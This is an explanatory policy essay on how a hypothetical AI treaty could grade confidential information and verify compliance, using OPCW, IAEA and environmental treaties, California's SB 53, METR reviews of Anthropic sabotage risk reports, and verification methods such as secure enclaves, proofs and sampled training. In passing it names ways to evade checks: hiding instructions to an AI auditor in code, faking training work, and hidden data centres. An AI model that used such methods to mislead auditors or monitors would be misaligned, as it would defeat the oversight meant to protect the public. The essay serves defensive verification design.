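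Iran was the subject of these reports and had its own reasons to want less of them circulated, but its objection to the "restricted distribution" label makes some sense, because the label limits readership without indicating how much harm a leak would do. The OPCW avoids this confusion by treating level and readership separately. A general right to withhold consent is a much worse idea, since the state under investigation could keep the results from everyone outside the agency. The standard agreement gives states no such general right. If the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, the Board may make the non-compliance reports provided for in the statute.

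### An illustrative schedule for AI

The schedule below illustrates how these ideas could apply to an AI treaty. It has five audiences, but there could be fewer or more. The handling grades use the OPCW's names.

| Who may see it | What they would see | Handling grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Numbers of declared runs and inspections; each country's civilian chips, rounded; the list of required safety tests | None | Outsiders can see that the system is working, and rivals could estimate most of this anyway |
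| All parties | Size of each declared run; chip count at each civilian site; whether a model passed the required tests | Restricted | Each party needs these facts to judge whether others comply |
| Cleared panel of experts | Dates and logs of civilian runs; detailed evaluation scores; number of chips at military sites | Protected | Experts need them to test the declarations, but rivals could exploit them |
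| Named individuals | Summaries of training recipes; weaknesses that testers found; locations of military sites; sources of tips | Highly Protected | Few people need them, and one leak could do lasting harm |
| Inspectors on site only | Model weights; training code; logs of military clusters | Highly Protected during use | Nobody could reverse the loss of the weights, and military logs show a state's current work |

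All parties receive compute totals because the treaty limits them. They also receive civilian chip counts so that any government can check the two figures against each other.

Every party should learn whether a model passed its evaluations, but detailed scores should be restricted because they show rivals how close a developer has come to a dangerous capability. The experts on the panel need those scores to judge the quality of the tests. Information about weaknesses, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, goes to named individuals because anyone who learns it can use it at once.

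Training recipes, the methods and settings a developer uses to turn data and computing power into a model, are much easier to memorize than weights. A large model's weights run to hundreds of billions of numbers or more, while a good training method may fit on a page. Viewing the code on site prevents copying, but an inspector could still learn the method and tell a competitor. Protecting recipes therefore depends mainly on who sees them, whereas weights can be protected mainly by controlling where they are viewed. The body might send only one or two inspectors who had agreed not to work for a rival developer, and they might take away only a statement of whether the run used a forbidden technique.

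The schedule has to include military sites, or State A could move any run it liked into one. The standard nuclear agreement provides a precedent for disclosing only a number. It lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty permits, such as submarine fuel. The state tells the agency the total quantity and composition but no classified details of the activity. The schedule similarly gives the body the number of military chips, although it also lets a few people know where they are. But the body learns less from a chip count than from an amount of nuclear material. An amount of uranium limits how many bombs a state could make from it, whereas a chip count doesn't show what the chips were computing.

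### State A's file under this schedule

The file on the disputed training run would spread across most of the schedule.

- State A's declaration of 10^25 operations and the count of 3,300 chips at the declared site go to all parties. With these figures, State B can repeat the inspectors' calculation for itself.
- The dates of the run and the logs from the declared site go to the panel, which checks them against the declaration.
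- State B's report from its engineer goes to named individuals, at whatever grade State B chooses. The panel receives a version without the details that point to the engineer.
- The number of chips at the military site goes to the panel, and the location to named individuals, even though State B may already know both.
- The logs of the military cluster stay with State A. Two inspectors, say, read them there and report whether the jobs they describe could have included the missing 9 × 10^25 operations.

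State B sits on the body's council but sees no more of the investigation's information than any other party, apart from what it supplied itself. If State B's delegates could read the panel's papers, State A would have good reason to keep inspectors out.

The inspectors' report would contain material at several levels, and the whole document would be classified at the highest of them. To make the less sensitive material easier to share, the OPCW lets authors either grade each paragraph separately or put everything confidential in an annex to an otherwise unclassified report. In State A's case the annex seems better, because blacked-out paragraphs would show how much the inspectors had found at the military site.

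### Too much secrecy

The incentives in such a system mostly push grades upwards. A state loses almost nothing by grading a harmless document too high, while an official who grades a sensitive one too low may face an investigation. The OPCW's default rules have the same effect. Unmarked sensitive information found on site gets the top grade, new documents take at least the grade of their most sensitive source, and nobody can lower a grade that a state chose without that state's consent.

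Because an item's classification level doesn't decide who sees it, over-classification at the OPCW should not deprive other members of the declarations they are due, but it does slow the work. Under procedures the OPCW described in 2008, a state's representative delivered confidential documents by hand and by appointment, in a particular room with two staff members present. An AI body that handled every routine chip count this way would soon need many more staff to handle documents. Worse, its analysts would find it harder to compare documents from different countries, which is often how omissions are found.

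Governments faced a related problem when they negotiated the Additional Protocol in 1996 and 1997. Germany proposed that a state should be able to request managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that still let the state show compliance, to protect "classified" information. The Netherlands objected that a state could then put that label on whatever it wanted, and the chairman found a general feeling against the phrase. The final text lets a state request managed access to protect information useful for making nuclear weapons, for safety or physical security, or to protect commercial secrets. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the state decides which items qualify, but the agency decides which activities it still needs to carry out.

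An AI treaty could use a similar list for its higher grades. But the nuclear negotiators also left out "national security" as too open to interpretation, and the United States and China would probably insist on it for military AI. Leaving it out was easier for the nuclear committee because most of the states that would accept the protocol's full obligations had no nuclear weapons to hide. An AI treaty might allow national security as a reason only for sites that a state had already listed as military, so that the state could not suddenly use it to cover a civilian run.

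Requiring companies to justify in writing each paragraph they want protected would also make them less likely to mark the entire file. The NRC, the US regulator of civilian nuclear power, asks firms seeking protection for information they submit in connection with IAEA safeguards to identify the document, or the relevant part of it, and to state their reasons in full.

The case for originator control is also weaker for information that states are obliged to provide. A treaty can compel State A to declare its training runs, so the body could set a standard grade for declarations and make State A argue for a higher one. Nobody can compel State B to pass on a tip, so suppliers of tips should keep full control over the grade, even if they sometimes abuse that control.

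### Items that reveal more together

Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. When OPCW staff combine several sources in a new document, they must grade it higher than any of those sources if the combination is more sensitive.

Suppose State A publishes that it has 45,000 advanced chips, and its declarations to the other parties list 15,000 at civilian sites. The other parties could then subtract to find that about 30,000 are in military hands, a figure the schedule reserves for the panel. The public row therefore includes only civilian chips.

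Training runs have the same problem. If all parties knew the size of State A's run, the number of chips and the exact duration, they could divide one by the others:

10^25 operations ÷ (3,300 chips × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10^14 operations per chip per second

That is 35% of the chip's rated speed, and competitors can infer from it how efficiently State A's engineers run a large cluster. The schedule restricts the dates to the panel so that the parties cannot complete the calculation. This protection is partial, because the parties might still estimate the duration from satellite images of cooling equipment or from the model's release date.

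The OPCW's rule applies when staff write something new, so it does not cover a government that combines two documents it received at different times. However, the OPCW records every recipient of confidential information. An AI body could keep a similar record and check it before each release to see what the recipient could work out by combining the new information with what it already has. The body would never know everything a government had learned from its own spies, so giving ranges from the start would be safer for the most sensitive figures.

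### When a grade should end

At the OPCW, a state may specify how long a classification should last. If it doesn't, the classification lasts indefinitely. This fits poorly with the treaty's annex, which calls for clear criteria to justify how long information remains confidential. The Director-General may ask states to agree to lower old classifications, but a state has no particular reason to reply. Even declassified information needs separate approval before the organisation can release it.

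AI information loses its sensitivity at very different rates. Run sizes and logs become less sensitive quickly, so under the illustrative schedule, run totals could become public after two years and civilian logs could be shared with all parties after three. Training recipes might stay at their existing access level for five years, with a right to extend the period if the developer still uses the method.

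Other items should stay protected until a particular event occurs. A weakness in a model's safeguards should remain secret until the developer has fixed it or withdrawn the model. A military site's location is sensitive for as long as the site is in use, and a source's name may be sensitive for that person's lifetime. Model weights should stay on site indefinitely unless the developer publishes them itself, because an old model can still be dangerous and becomes cheaper to run as chips improve.

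An AI treaty could also reverse the OPCW's default, so that a grade expired on a fixed date unless the supplier of the information applied for an extension and gave a reason. The supplier would need to know that date before handing anything over. If the body could bring the date forward afterwards, governments and companies would have to plan for the earliest possible release, and many would share less information.

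## The case for open findings and outside review

Under the illustrative schedule, the public would learn little more than how many training runs and inspections there had been, and roughly how many civilian chips each country had. A treaty could instead treat information as open unless its owner showed what harm disclosure would do. Several environmental treaties do this for information about health and safety, and some AI companies have begun to let outside reviewers read material they withhold from the public.

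### Why secrecy should be the exception

A closed body can make mistakes that nobody outside it can notice. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, issued a report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed this argument with access to some unpublished material. METR (2026) found a minor error in the report, which had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one, and judged the survey too small and too crude to reveal much about the overall risk. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because evidence gathered since the model's release pointed the same way.

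Suppose each reader of a document has a 5% chance of noticing a particular error. If ten cleared officials read it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them notices. With sixty readers, the chance is about 95%. Real officials would probably do worse, because a body tends to hire people with similar training who trust each other's work. But outsiders can only find errors in what they are allowed to see, so publishing a one-line conclusion to millions of people may not help at all.

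Capture is harder to detect than error. A body that thoroughly inspected a powerful member and found nothing would publish no findings, and neither would a body that had agreed not to look. Outsiders could tell these cases apart only if they knew which inspections the body had requested and which had taken place.

A state can also use commercial secrecy to hide a breach. The OPCW bans this, but the ban depends largely on the good faith of the state it is meant to restrain, which can refuse to have the confidentiality markings on its own information removed.

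Finally, the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no seat on the body's council. A hospital in a country with no AI industry cannot ask for the inspectors' report. It needs to know whether a widely available model can help someone make a pathogen, and whom to call if someone does, but it doesn't need the training code. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, investors and insurers need reliable ways to find out whether the safeguards a company promised exist. They add that publication alone can't provide this, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret.

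### Facts that may never be confidential

The main legal device for limiting secrecy is a rule, agreed in advance, that certain facts can't be confidential whoever owns them. One example is in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, which covers trade in living modified organisms such as genetically engineered crops. An exporter, called the notifier, sends information to the importing country and may ask it to keep some of this confidential. Article 21(6) excludes four things from that protection:

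- the notifier's name and address
- "a general description of the living modified organism or organisms"
- a summary of the risk assessment, which covers effects on biological diversity and takes account of risks to human health
- "any methods and plans for emergency response"

Two pollution treaties exempt a broad category of information from confidentiality, rather than a list of items. Under Article 9(5) of the *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), which covers toxic chemicals that last a long time in the environment, "information on health and safety of humans and the environment" does not count as confidential. Parties that exchange other information must protect any confidential parts "as mutually agreed". Article 17(5) of the Minamata Convention on mercury, in the text published by the UK government (2017), has the same wording.

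The broad category would work badly for AI. Knowing that a pesticide causes cancer doesn't help anyone make the pesticide. But a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is plainly information about safety, and the schedule reserves it for named individuals. A treaty that copied the Stockholm wording would force the body either to publish such prompts or to argue each time about what "safety" means. A closed list avoids this but will miss dangers the drafters didn't foresee, so the parties should be able to add to it without renegotiating the treaty.

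The Rotterdam Convention, on trade in hazardous chemicals, recognises companies' right to confidentiality but gives more detailed guidance than the Stockholm Convention on what they may not withhold, according to *A Consolidated Guide to the Chemical Codes and Conventions*. The information they may not withhold includes the contents of two annexes, which the UK government (2004) published with the treaty. A country that bans or severely restricts a chemical, for example, must report any estimates it has of how much was produced, imported, exported and used. A country proposing controls on a dangerous pesticide must describe the incidents it caused. These two requirements are fairly close to reporting the size of a training run and reporting an AI accident.

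An AI treaty might borrow from all of these. The list below is only a sketch. Its right-hand column matters as much as the left because developers will want to know where disclosure stops.

| Never confidential | Nearest treaty parallel | Still protected |
|---|---|---|
| Which company or agency trained a declared model, and in which country | Cartagena: notifier's name and address | Names of staff; location of military sites |
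| A general description of the model, with the size of its training run to the nearest power of ten | Cartagena: general description; Rotterdam: quantities | Exact size, dates, training methods, weights |
| Which dangers the developer tested for, and whether the model crossed a threshold | Cartagena: summary of the risk assessment | Detailed scores, test questions |
| Incidents that harmed people or nearly did, and what users should do | Rotterdam: description of incidents | The method of attack, until the developer has fixed the weakness |
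| Emergency plans, including whom to contact | Cartagena: emergency response | Security arrangements at particular sites |
| Whether the body received the access it asked for | Minamata: public information on what a party does to meet its obligations | What inspectors saw |

This would make public some facts that the illustrative schedule reserves for the parties, such as whether a model passed its tests.

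In the dispute between State A and State B, readers would learn that State A had declared a run of about 10^25 operations and whether the body had asked to inspect a second site and been refused, but not where the site was. They could also learn of the dispute well before the body decided whether to accuse anybody, which raises separate problems.

Existing treaties show several weaknesses in a list of this kind. The first is that information can go unpublished even if it isn't confidential. Roughly speaking, the Stockholm Convention requires parties to promote public access to available information within their capabilities, but a country that never measured a pollutant has no measurements to release. A developer that never tested a model for biological risks would likewise have no result to disclose, so an AI treaty would need to require the tests as well.

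The Cartagena list also has a gap when an application is withdrawn. It applies "without prejudice" to a rule that protects the notifier's commercial information after withdrawal, including information whose confidentiality is in dispute. This is reasonable for a seed company that has changed its mind about a market. But an AI developer might withdraw a model because it failed its safety tests, and other developers would want to know what danger the tests found. The drafters should state that the list still applies to withdrawn models.

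Somebody also has to decide whether a particular document falls within the list. Under the Cartagena Protocol, the importing country may ask the notifier to justify a claim of confidentiality and may reject the claim. Before disclosing anything, the country must inform and consult the notifier and offer an internal review. This is much better than the OPCW's arrangement, because the owner of the information gets a hearing but no veto. An AI body could do the same with a fixed deadline of perhaps thirty days, since a ruling would be of little use once a newer model had replaced the disputed one.

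All these precedents concern commercial products. None of the treaties requires armed forces to disclose what their equipment does, and the great powers would probably insist on excluding military models from the list. The precedents are therefore good evidence that governments will accept limits on trade secrecy, but very weak evidence that they will do the same for military secrets.

### Redactions with reasons

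Most documents would mix facts from the list with details that deserve protection. A developer could black out those details and explain why. California already requires such explanations under its law SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and which the state's Attorney General can enforce with civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). When large developers release a new frontier model (one of the most capable), they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and whether outside evaluators took part, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

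California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A reader can therefore see that something is missing, roughly what kind of thing it is and which justification the developer chose, but not whether the justification is true. The obligation to keep the original helps, because an investigator who obtained it could compare the two versions, and a developer that expects this has some reason to be honest. The five-year retention period may be too short for a treaty, because the evidence might be gone if a dispute about a run started in the sixth year. The body should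 be able to order a developer to keep a file for longer.

The law is vague about how much a developer may withhold. Martinez observes in a law review note that it leaves developers unsure which justifications for withholding are sufficient. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no standards for the disclosures. Two developers could both comply fully and still publish reports that nobody could usefully compare. A treaty body could prevent this with a standard form and a short list of permitted reasons for withholding information.

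California also has a closed tier. Reports of serious incidents and periodic summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from the public records law (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public gets an anonymised annual report, due to start by 1 January 2027 according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Outsiders will be able to compare it with incidents reported in the press, but the companies may not stay anonymous for long when only a handful could have been involved.

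Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires regulators to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. If a police or immigration authority has developed a high-risk system itself, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only inspectors with a suitable security clearance may see them. These rules are a sensible way to persuade companies to share information, but they give outsiders almost nothing to check except that a regulator had the power to look. The duty to delete could also hinder outside review, because the evidence for a decision may no longer exist when someone reviews it later. California's rule keeps the evidence with the developer, which seems better for a treaty body that wants to hold as little information as possible.

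### Reviewers who read the full text

An outside reviewer can check whether a redaction is justified without making the hidden text public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted versions of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. METR examined how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had weighed its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any hidden passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found that the redactions were small and covered topics such as data filtering and training methods. METR also confirmed that the published version marked each redaction in place, so readers could be reasonably sure the rest was intact.

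The review changed what the public saw. Some redacted passages explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. METR considered these passages material to its conclusions and asked for a summary. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, but did not give the number. A treaty body could treat the logs of State A's civilian run similarly, by telling the public that the records exist and that named reviewers have read them.

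METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. Anthropic had labeled four as intellectual property and the fifth as "public safety". METR thought the labels broadly appropriate, but said that one of the four passages marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and it would have changed the fifth label to "public safety and operational security". It also thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. Someone who saw only the redacted report could not have made even these small corrections.

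Anyone could find other problems by comparing public documents. The report stated that none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic's public system card for the model showed that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. If a body published only its final tally, outside readers would not learn that answers had changed.

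The arrangement still depends heavily on the companies. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the March review, and METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about training. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the final publication. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and said that its need for good relations with companies had affected its choices. METR stands by its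 conclusions, and it deserves credit for being open about these limits.

Outside review is not guaranteed either. Anthropic's policy is to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review, as quoted in the LessWrong commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not. A treaty would have to make review compulsory, and the body would have to choose the reviewers and pay them.

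### How much an audit can prove

Readers also need to know how deeply a reviewer could look. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation, including its security, internal use of models and decision-making. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

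AAL-1 matches current best practice, and the paper recommends it for all frontier developers. AAL-2, which requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements, is a near-term goal for the leading ones. The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. This admission is more credible because many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do such assessments and would benefit from more demand for them.

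A state that had secretly spent a billion dollars on chips would certainly try to deceive treaty inspectors, and only the highest assurance level is meant to rule out deception. In State A's case, an audit at AAL-2 could establish whether the declared run matched the developer's records and accounts, but not whether a military site had a second set of records. Printing the level beside each finding would at least stop readers from mistaking a match with the developer's records for proof that no others exist.

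Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If State A's developer moved its training to a new data centre, the old finding would expire automatically. Companies would publish a summary or a redacted report, while their boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full one. A separate organisation would set standards for auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The paper models this organisation on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. An outsider could then check who had approved the auditor, how deep the audit went and whether it was still valid, without seeing the evidence.

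### What rivals could infer

One objection to publishing findings is that rivals can combine each new detail with what they already have to work out more. The body can later release something it wrongly kept secret, but it can't take back a published fact.

Much of this harm depends on how precise the published figures are. If the public sees only the nearest power of ten, State A's run could be anything from about 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 operations. The calculation that gave 35% of the chips' rated speed from exact figures then gives a range of 11% to 111%, which is no use to a competitor. The public still learns what it needs, because the two states' claims differ by a factor of ten. The rounding doesn't protect State A from the other parties, since they receive the exact figure under the schedule.

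Compared with deciding case by case, a fixed list also makes it easier to control what outsiders can infer. If the body always releases the same items in the same form, it can ask specialists to try to reconstruct secrets from them before the treaty takes effect, then remove or blur whatever helps too much. It would have to repeat the test whenever the parties added an item.

Redactions can also reveal sensitive information. Marking each one in place, as Anthropic did, suits a company report, but in military records it could show when something sensitive happened. For military records, the body should probably publish only the number of redactions and the reasons for them, and let a reviewer confirm the count.

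The objection is strongest for dangerous models that a developer uses internally and hasn't released. Naming a company whose model crossed a biological threshold would tell thieves what to steal, and it wouldn't help the public avoid the model, which isn't on sale. But people could be harmed if the model were stolen or misused. A treaty could follow California in sending the details to officials, and publish a yearly count of unreleased models that crossed a threshold. It could name the company when the model was released or when an incident put outsiders at risk.

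## The case for checking compliance without seeing the secrets

Cleared officials and outside reviewers both have to read the secrets before they can vouch for compliance. A compliance body could instead ask the developer to run an agreed test on its own data, under conditions that prevent cheating, and hand over only the result. Nobody working for the body would see the weights, the training code or the logs.

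In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues for checking compliance without seeing the secrets. An inspector who visits a weapons site remembers what was there and can't prove that he has forgotten it. But engineers can write a program that keeps only the answer, and both sides can read its code before it runs. A body that held only verdicts would also have little worth stealing, apart from tips such as State B's, which a person has to read.

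The body also has to keep its test questions secret, because developers might train a model to pass and because a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. The methods below would let the body test a model without seeing it or showing the developer the questions. Every member would also receive the same verdict. A country with no AI experts to put on a panel could check the signature on a result as easily as the United States could.

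### How a sealed test works

Suppose the treaty requires that biological test, and State A's developer agrees to take it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version and explains the hardware in detail. A check along these lines would have six steps.

1. The developer lodges a cryptographic commitment to the weights, like the one that would reveal edits to State A's logs. It puts the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash.
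2. The two sides agree on the code that will load the model, ask the questions and score the answers.
3. One side starts a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory with a new key and destroys the key when it stops.
4. The enclave produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. The processor hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the list with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
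5. Each side compares those hashes with the ones it expects. If they match, the developer sends in the weights and the body sends in the questions, both encrypted.
6. The code runs, and the enclave signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the test. The body confirms that the model's hash is the one the developer lodged at the start.

Each side can check the attestation for itself by building the software from the published source code and comparing the resulting hash with the attested one. If the build always produces an identical file, every honest builder gets the same hash, so a single person who gets a different one can expose a swap. Everyone still has to trust the chip maker, which doesn't publish the code for the lowest layers and issues the certificates showing that a signature came from a genuine chip.

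Developers may want to hide the code that runs the model as well as the weights. Trask and colleagues let them black out passages, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. An evaluator can therefore be fairly sure that the hidden code isn't copying the questions, without knowing what it does.

A hash commitment can expose a short secret. Nobody can guess a file of several billion weights, but if State A committed to a chip count below 100,000, State B could hash every number up to 100,000 and see which one matched. To prevent this, State A would have to append a long random number to the count before hashing and reveal that number only when it opened the commitment.

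### Four prototypes

Four groups have built versions of this since 2025. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran standard safety tests on an open model inside an enclave. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) had an AI auditor answer yes-or-no questions about private code. The similarly named *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) tied the result of a code check to a hash of the code. Trask and colleagues tested a commercial Google model.

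| Prototype | What it examined | Who could not see what | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed | Auditor: the weights. Developer: the test | 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, against 202 on a GPU |
| Rowstron | 21 public code collections, treated as private | Questioner: the code | About 20 to 85 minutes each |
| Imamura | Python scripts | Verifier: the script | Test of feasibility only |
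| Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a single H100 chip | Evaluator: the weights. Google: the questions | Slowdown under 5%, a figure from Nvidia |

Schnabl and colleagues used enclaves on ordinary processors, which explains most of the slowness. The paper's price table lists 100,000 tokens at $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost.

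The model had to be compressed to fit, and the compressed version answered 51.4% of knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A test for a dangerous ability would have to allow for that gap, or a model might pass only because it had been compressed. The design's final stage is useful because, after the audit, a user of the deployed model can receive a signed statement that its hash matches the audited one, so the developer can't pass the test with one model and sell another.

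Trask and colleagues come much closer to what a treaty would need. Their questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used GPT-2, which was already five years old, and only five rows of test data. Harack thinks the pilot's approach could be applied at scale today. That was optimistic on so little evidence, but the test on Gemini makes it more plausible, at least for commercial models.

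But Google owned the model, supplied the machine, and signed and verified the attestation. AVERI accepted this arrangement although some of the code was proprietary and it could not inspect all of it. That was reasonable for a first trial between organisations on good terms, but State B would be unlikely to accept a test in which State A had all of Google's roles. The largest models also need many linked chips, which Trask and colleagues name as the next step. They found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing cost does.

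Rowstron's method suits questions that have no numerical score, such as whether training code uses a forbidden technique. An AI model in the enclave reads the files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits, about as much as ten typed characters. This limit protects a file of weights very well but a training method less well, because a rival who already suspects a particular trick can confirm it with one question.

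In a control experiment, Rowstron paired each collection of code with the wrong research paper, and the system detected every mismatch. However, 18 of its 63 answers to three more subjective questions also changed, although the code was the same. A treaty body could not accuse a state based on answers that varied so much. The trial also only simulated an enclave, and it sent the code over the internet to one of Google's models. A dishonest developer could hide instructions to the auditor in its files. This would leave a signed record, but someone would have to suspect the attempt and check.

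An attestation gives the hash of the running program, which means little to an outsider who has never seen the program. Imamura's design addresses this with two certificates, one linking the hidden source code to the running program and the other linking the same source code to an audit result. So far he has tried the audit half on short scripts, with a syntax check and an off-the-shelf security scanner, and has only sketched how it would work for model weights. He also notes that a developer could run many audits and present only the favourable ones. A treaty body should therefore choose the test itself and require the developer to report every attempt.

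### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It is a file that lets a reader verify that someone carried out a stated computation correctly, without revealing anything about the private data. If the statement being proved includes the lodged commitment, the reader learns that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular question.

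A proof is quick to check, but producing one takes the developer a lot of computing power. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports timings for the zkLLM system on Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights. Proving one run took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. A test with 500 questions, one proof each, would occupy a machine for about 54 hours. That could be acceptable for a body that tested a model a few times a year, though the leading models are far larger. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a machine's memory limits what anyone can prove before its speed does.

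Proving State A's whole training run of 10^25 operations would take one machine more than four million years. A model of that size needs about 1.4 × 10^10 operations to process one token, so a proof covering 2,000 tokens would account for about 2.8 × 10^13 operations. The run would therefore need some 360 billion proofs, each taking 388 seconds.

Some methods need less computation, but they prove less. The protocol proposed in *Towards Verifiable AI* produces its evidence in milliseconds. Instead of a cryptographic guarantee, it relies on the assumption that a substitute model would leave visibly different values inside the network, and a state with good engineers would try to defeat that assumption. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a certificate for the outcome of training that takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce and under half a second to check. The method evaluates the finished model once, so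 the computation required doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. For the same reason, the certificate cannot establish how many operations the training used, which is the point in dispute between State A and State B.

Imamura adds that someone has to rewrite the whole test as arithmetic before anyone can prove its result. He considers this impractical for tasks such as auditing a large body of code. A treaty might use zero-knowledge proofs for a few simple claims between states that don't trust each other's chips, and enclaves for the rest.

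### Repeating a sample of the work

The body could check a long training run by repeating small parts of it. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights at regular intervals and lodges commitments to each snapshot and to the data used between them. Afterwards, the body picks some intervals at random. For each one, a small cluster that both sides trust starts from the first snapshot, repeats the training on the same data and checks that the result approximately matches the next snapshot.

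Suppose State A divided its run into 1,000 intervals and invented 10% of them. A sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one false interval. If only 1% were false, the chance would fall to 26%. A cluster of 1,000 chips of the same kind could repeat the 30 sampled intervals, or 3% of the run, in about ten days.

The body has to pick the intervals at random after the developer has made its commitments. Otherwise, the developer would prepare only the intervals it knew the body would pick. Even then, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a developer might craft data or code that makes false work look genuine, and that researchers still need to develop tests for this.

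Sampling is good at catching a developer that claims work it didn't do, but State B accuses State A of hiding work. Every declared interval could be genuine while State A trained another model elsewhere. The undeclared computing might even have helped the declared model, if a secret larger model had generated some of its training data. The sample would still match, because State A would have used exactly the data it declared.

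### Six layers of checks

In the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, the verifier checks that declared uses of AI chips are what the owner says and follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle perform both checks. The paper covers only computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. It is a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not gone through formal peer review when RAND released it.

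| Layer | How it works | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign what they compute | Designs that a rival state can trust; perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | Methods of analysis; the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and repeated work | Power readings show the total activity, and trusted chips repeat samples | Sensors, trusted clusters and defences against faked work |
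| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches in confidence | Whether enough people know, and will speak |
| Interviews | Staff answer narrow questions that both sides agreed | Whether staff can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments collect their own evidence | Whether other countries will believe it |

Baker and colleagues say that until engineers make substantial progress, a cheater could probably get around the three technical layers. Current chips have a poor security record, and replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and taps fit onto existing chips, but precise monitoring might need one device per chip.

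The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project would need many people to keep quiet. But a state could confine the work to a few loyal staff, and AI may do more of the engineering in future, which would leave fewer people who could talk. Whistleblowers and spies also reveal information, so these layers don't keep everything secret. Baker and colleagues propose limiting what is revealed by restricting interviews and whistleblowing to agreed topics.

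One layer can catch a breach that another misses. If three independent checks each had an even chance of catching a breach, a cheater would escape all of them one time in eight. But cheaters will look for a breach that all the layers are bad at catching, which is probably a hidden data centre.

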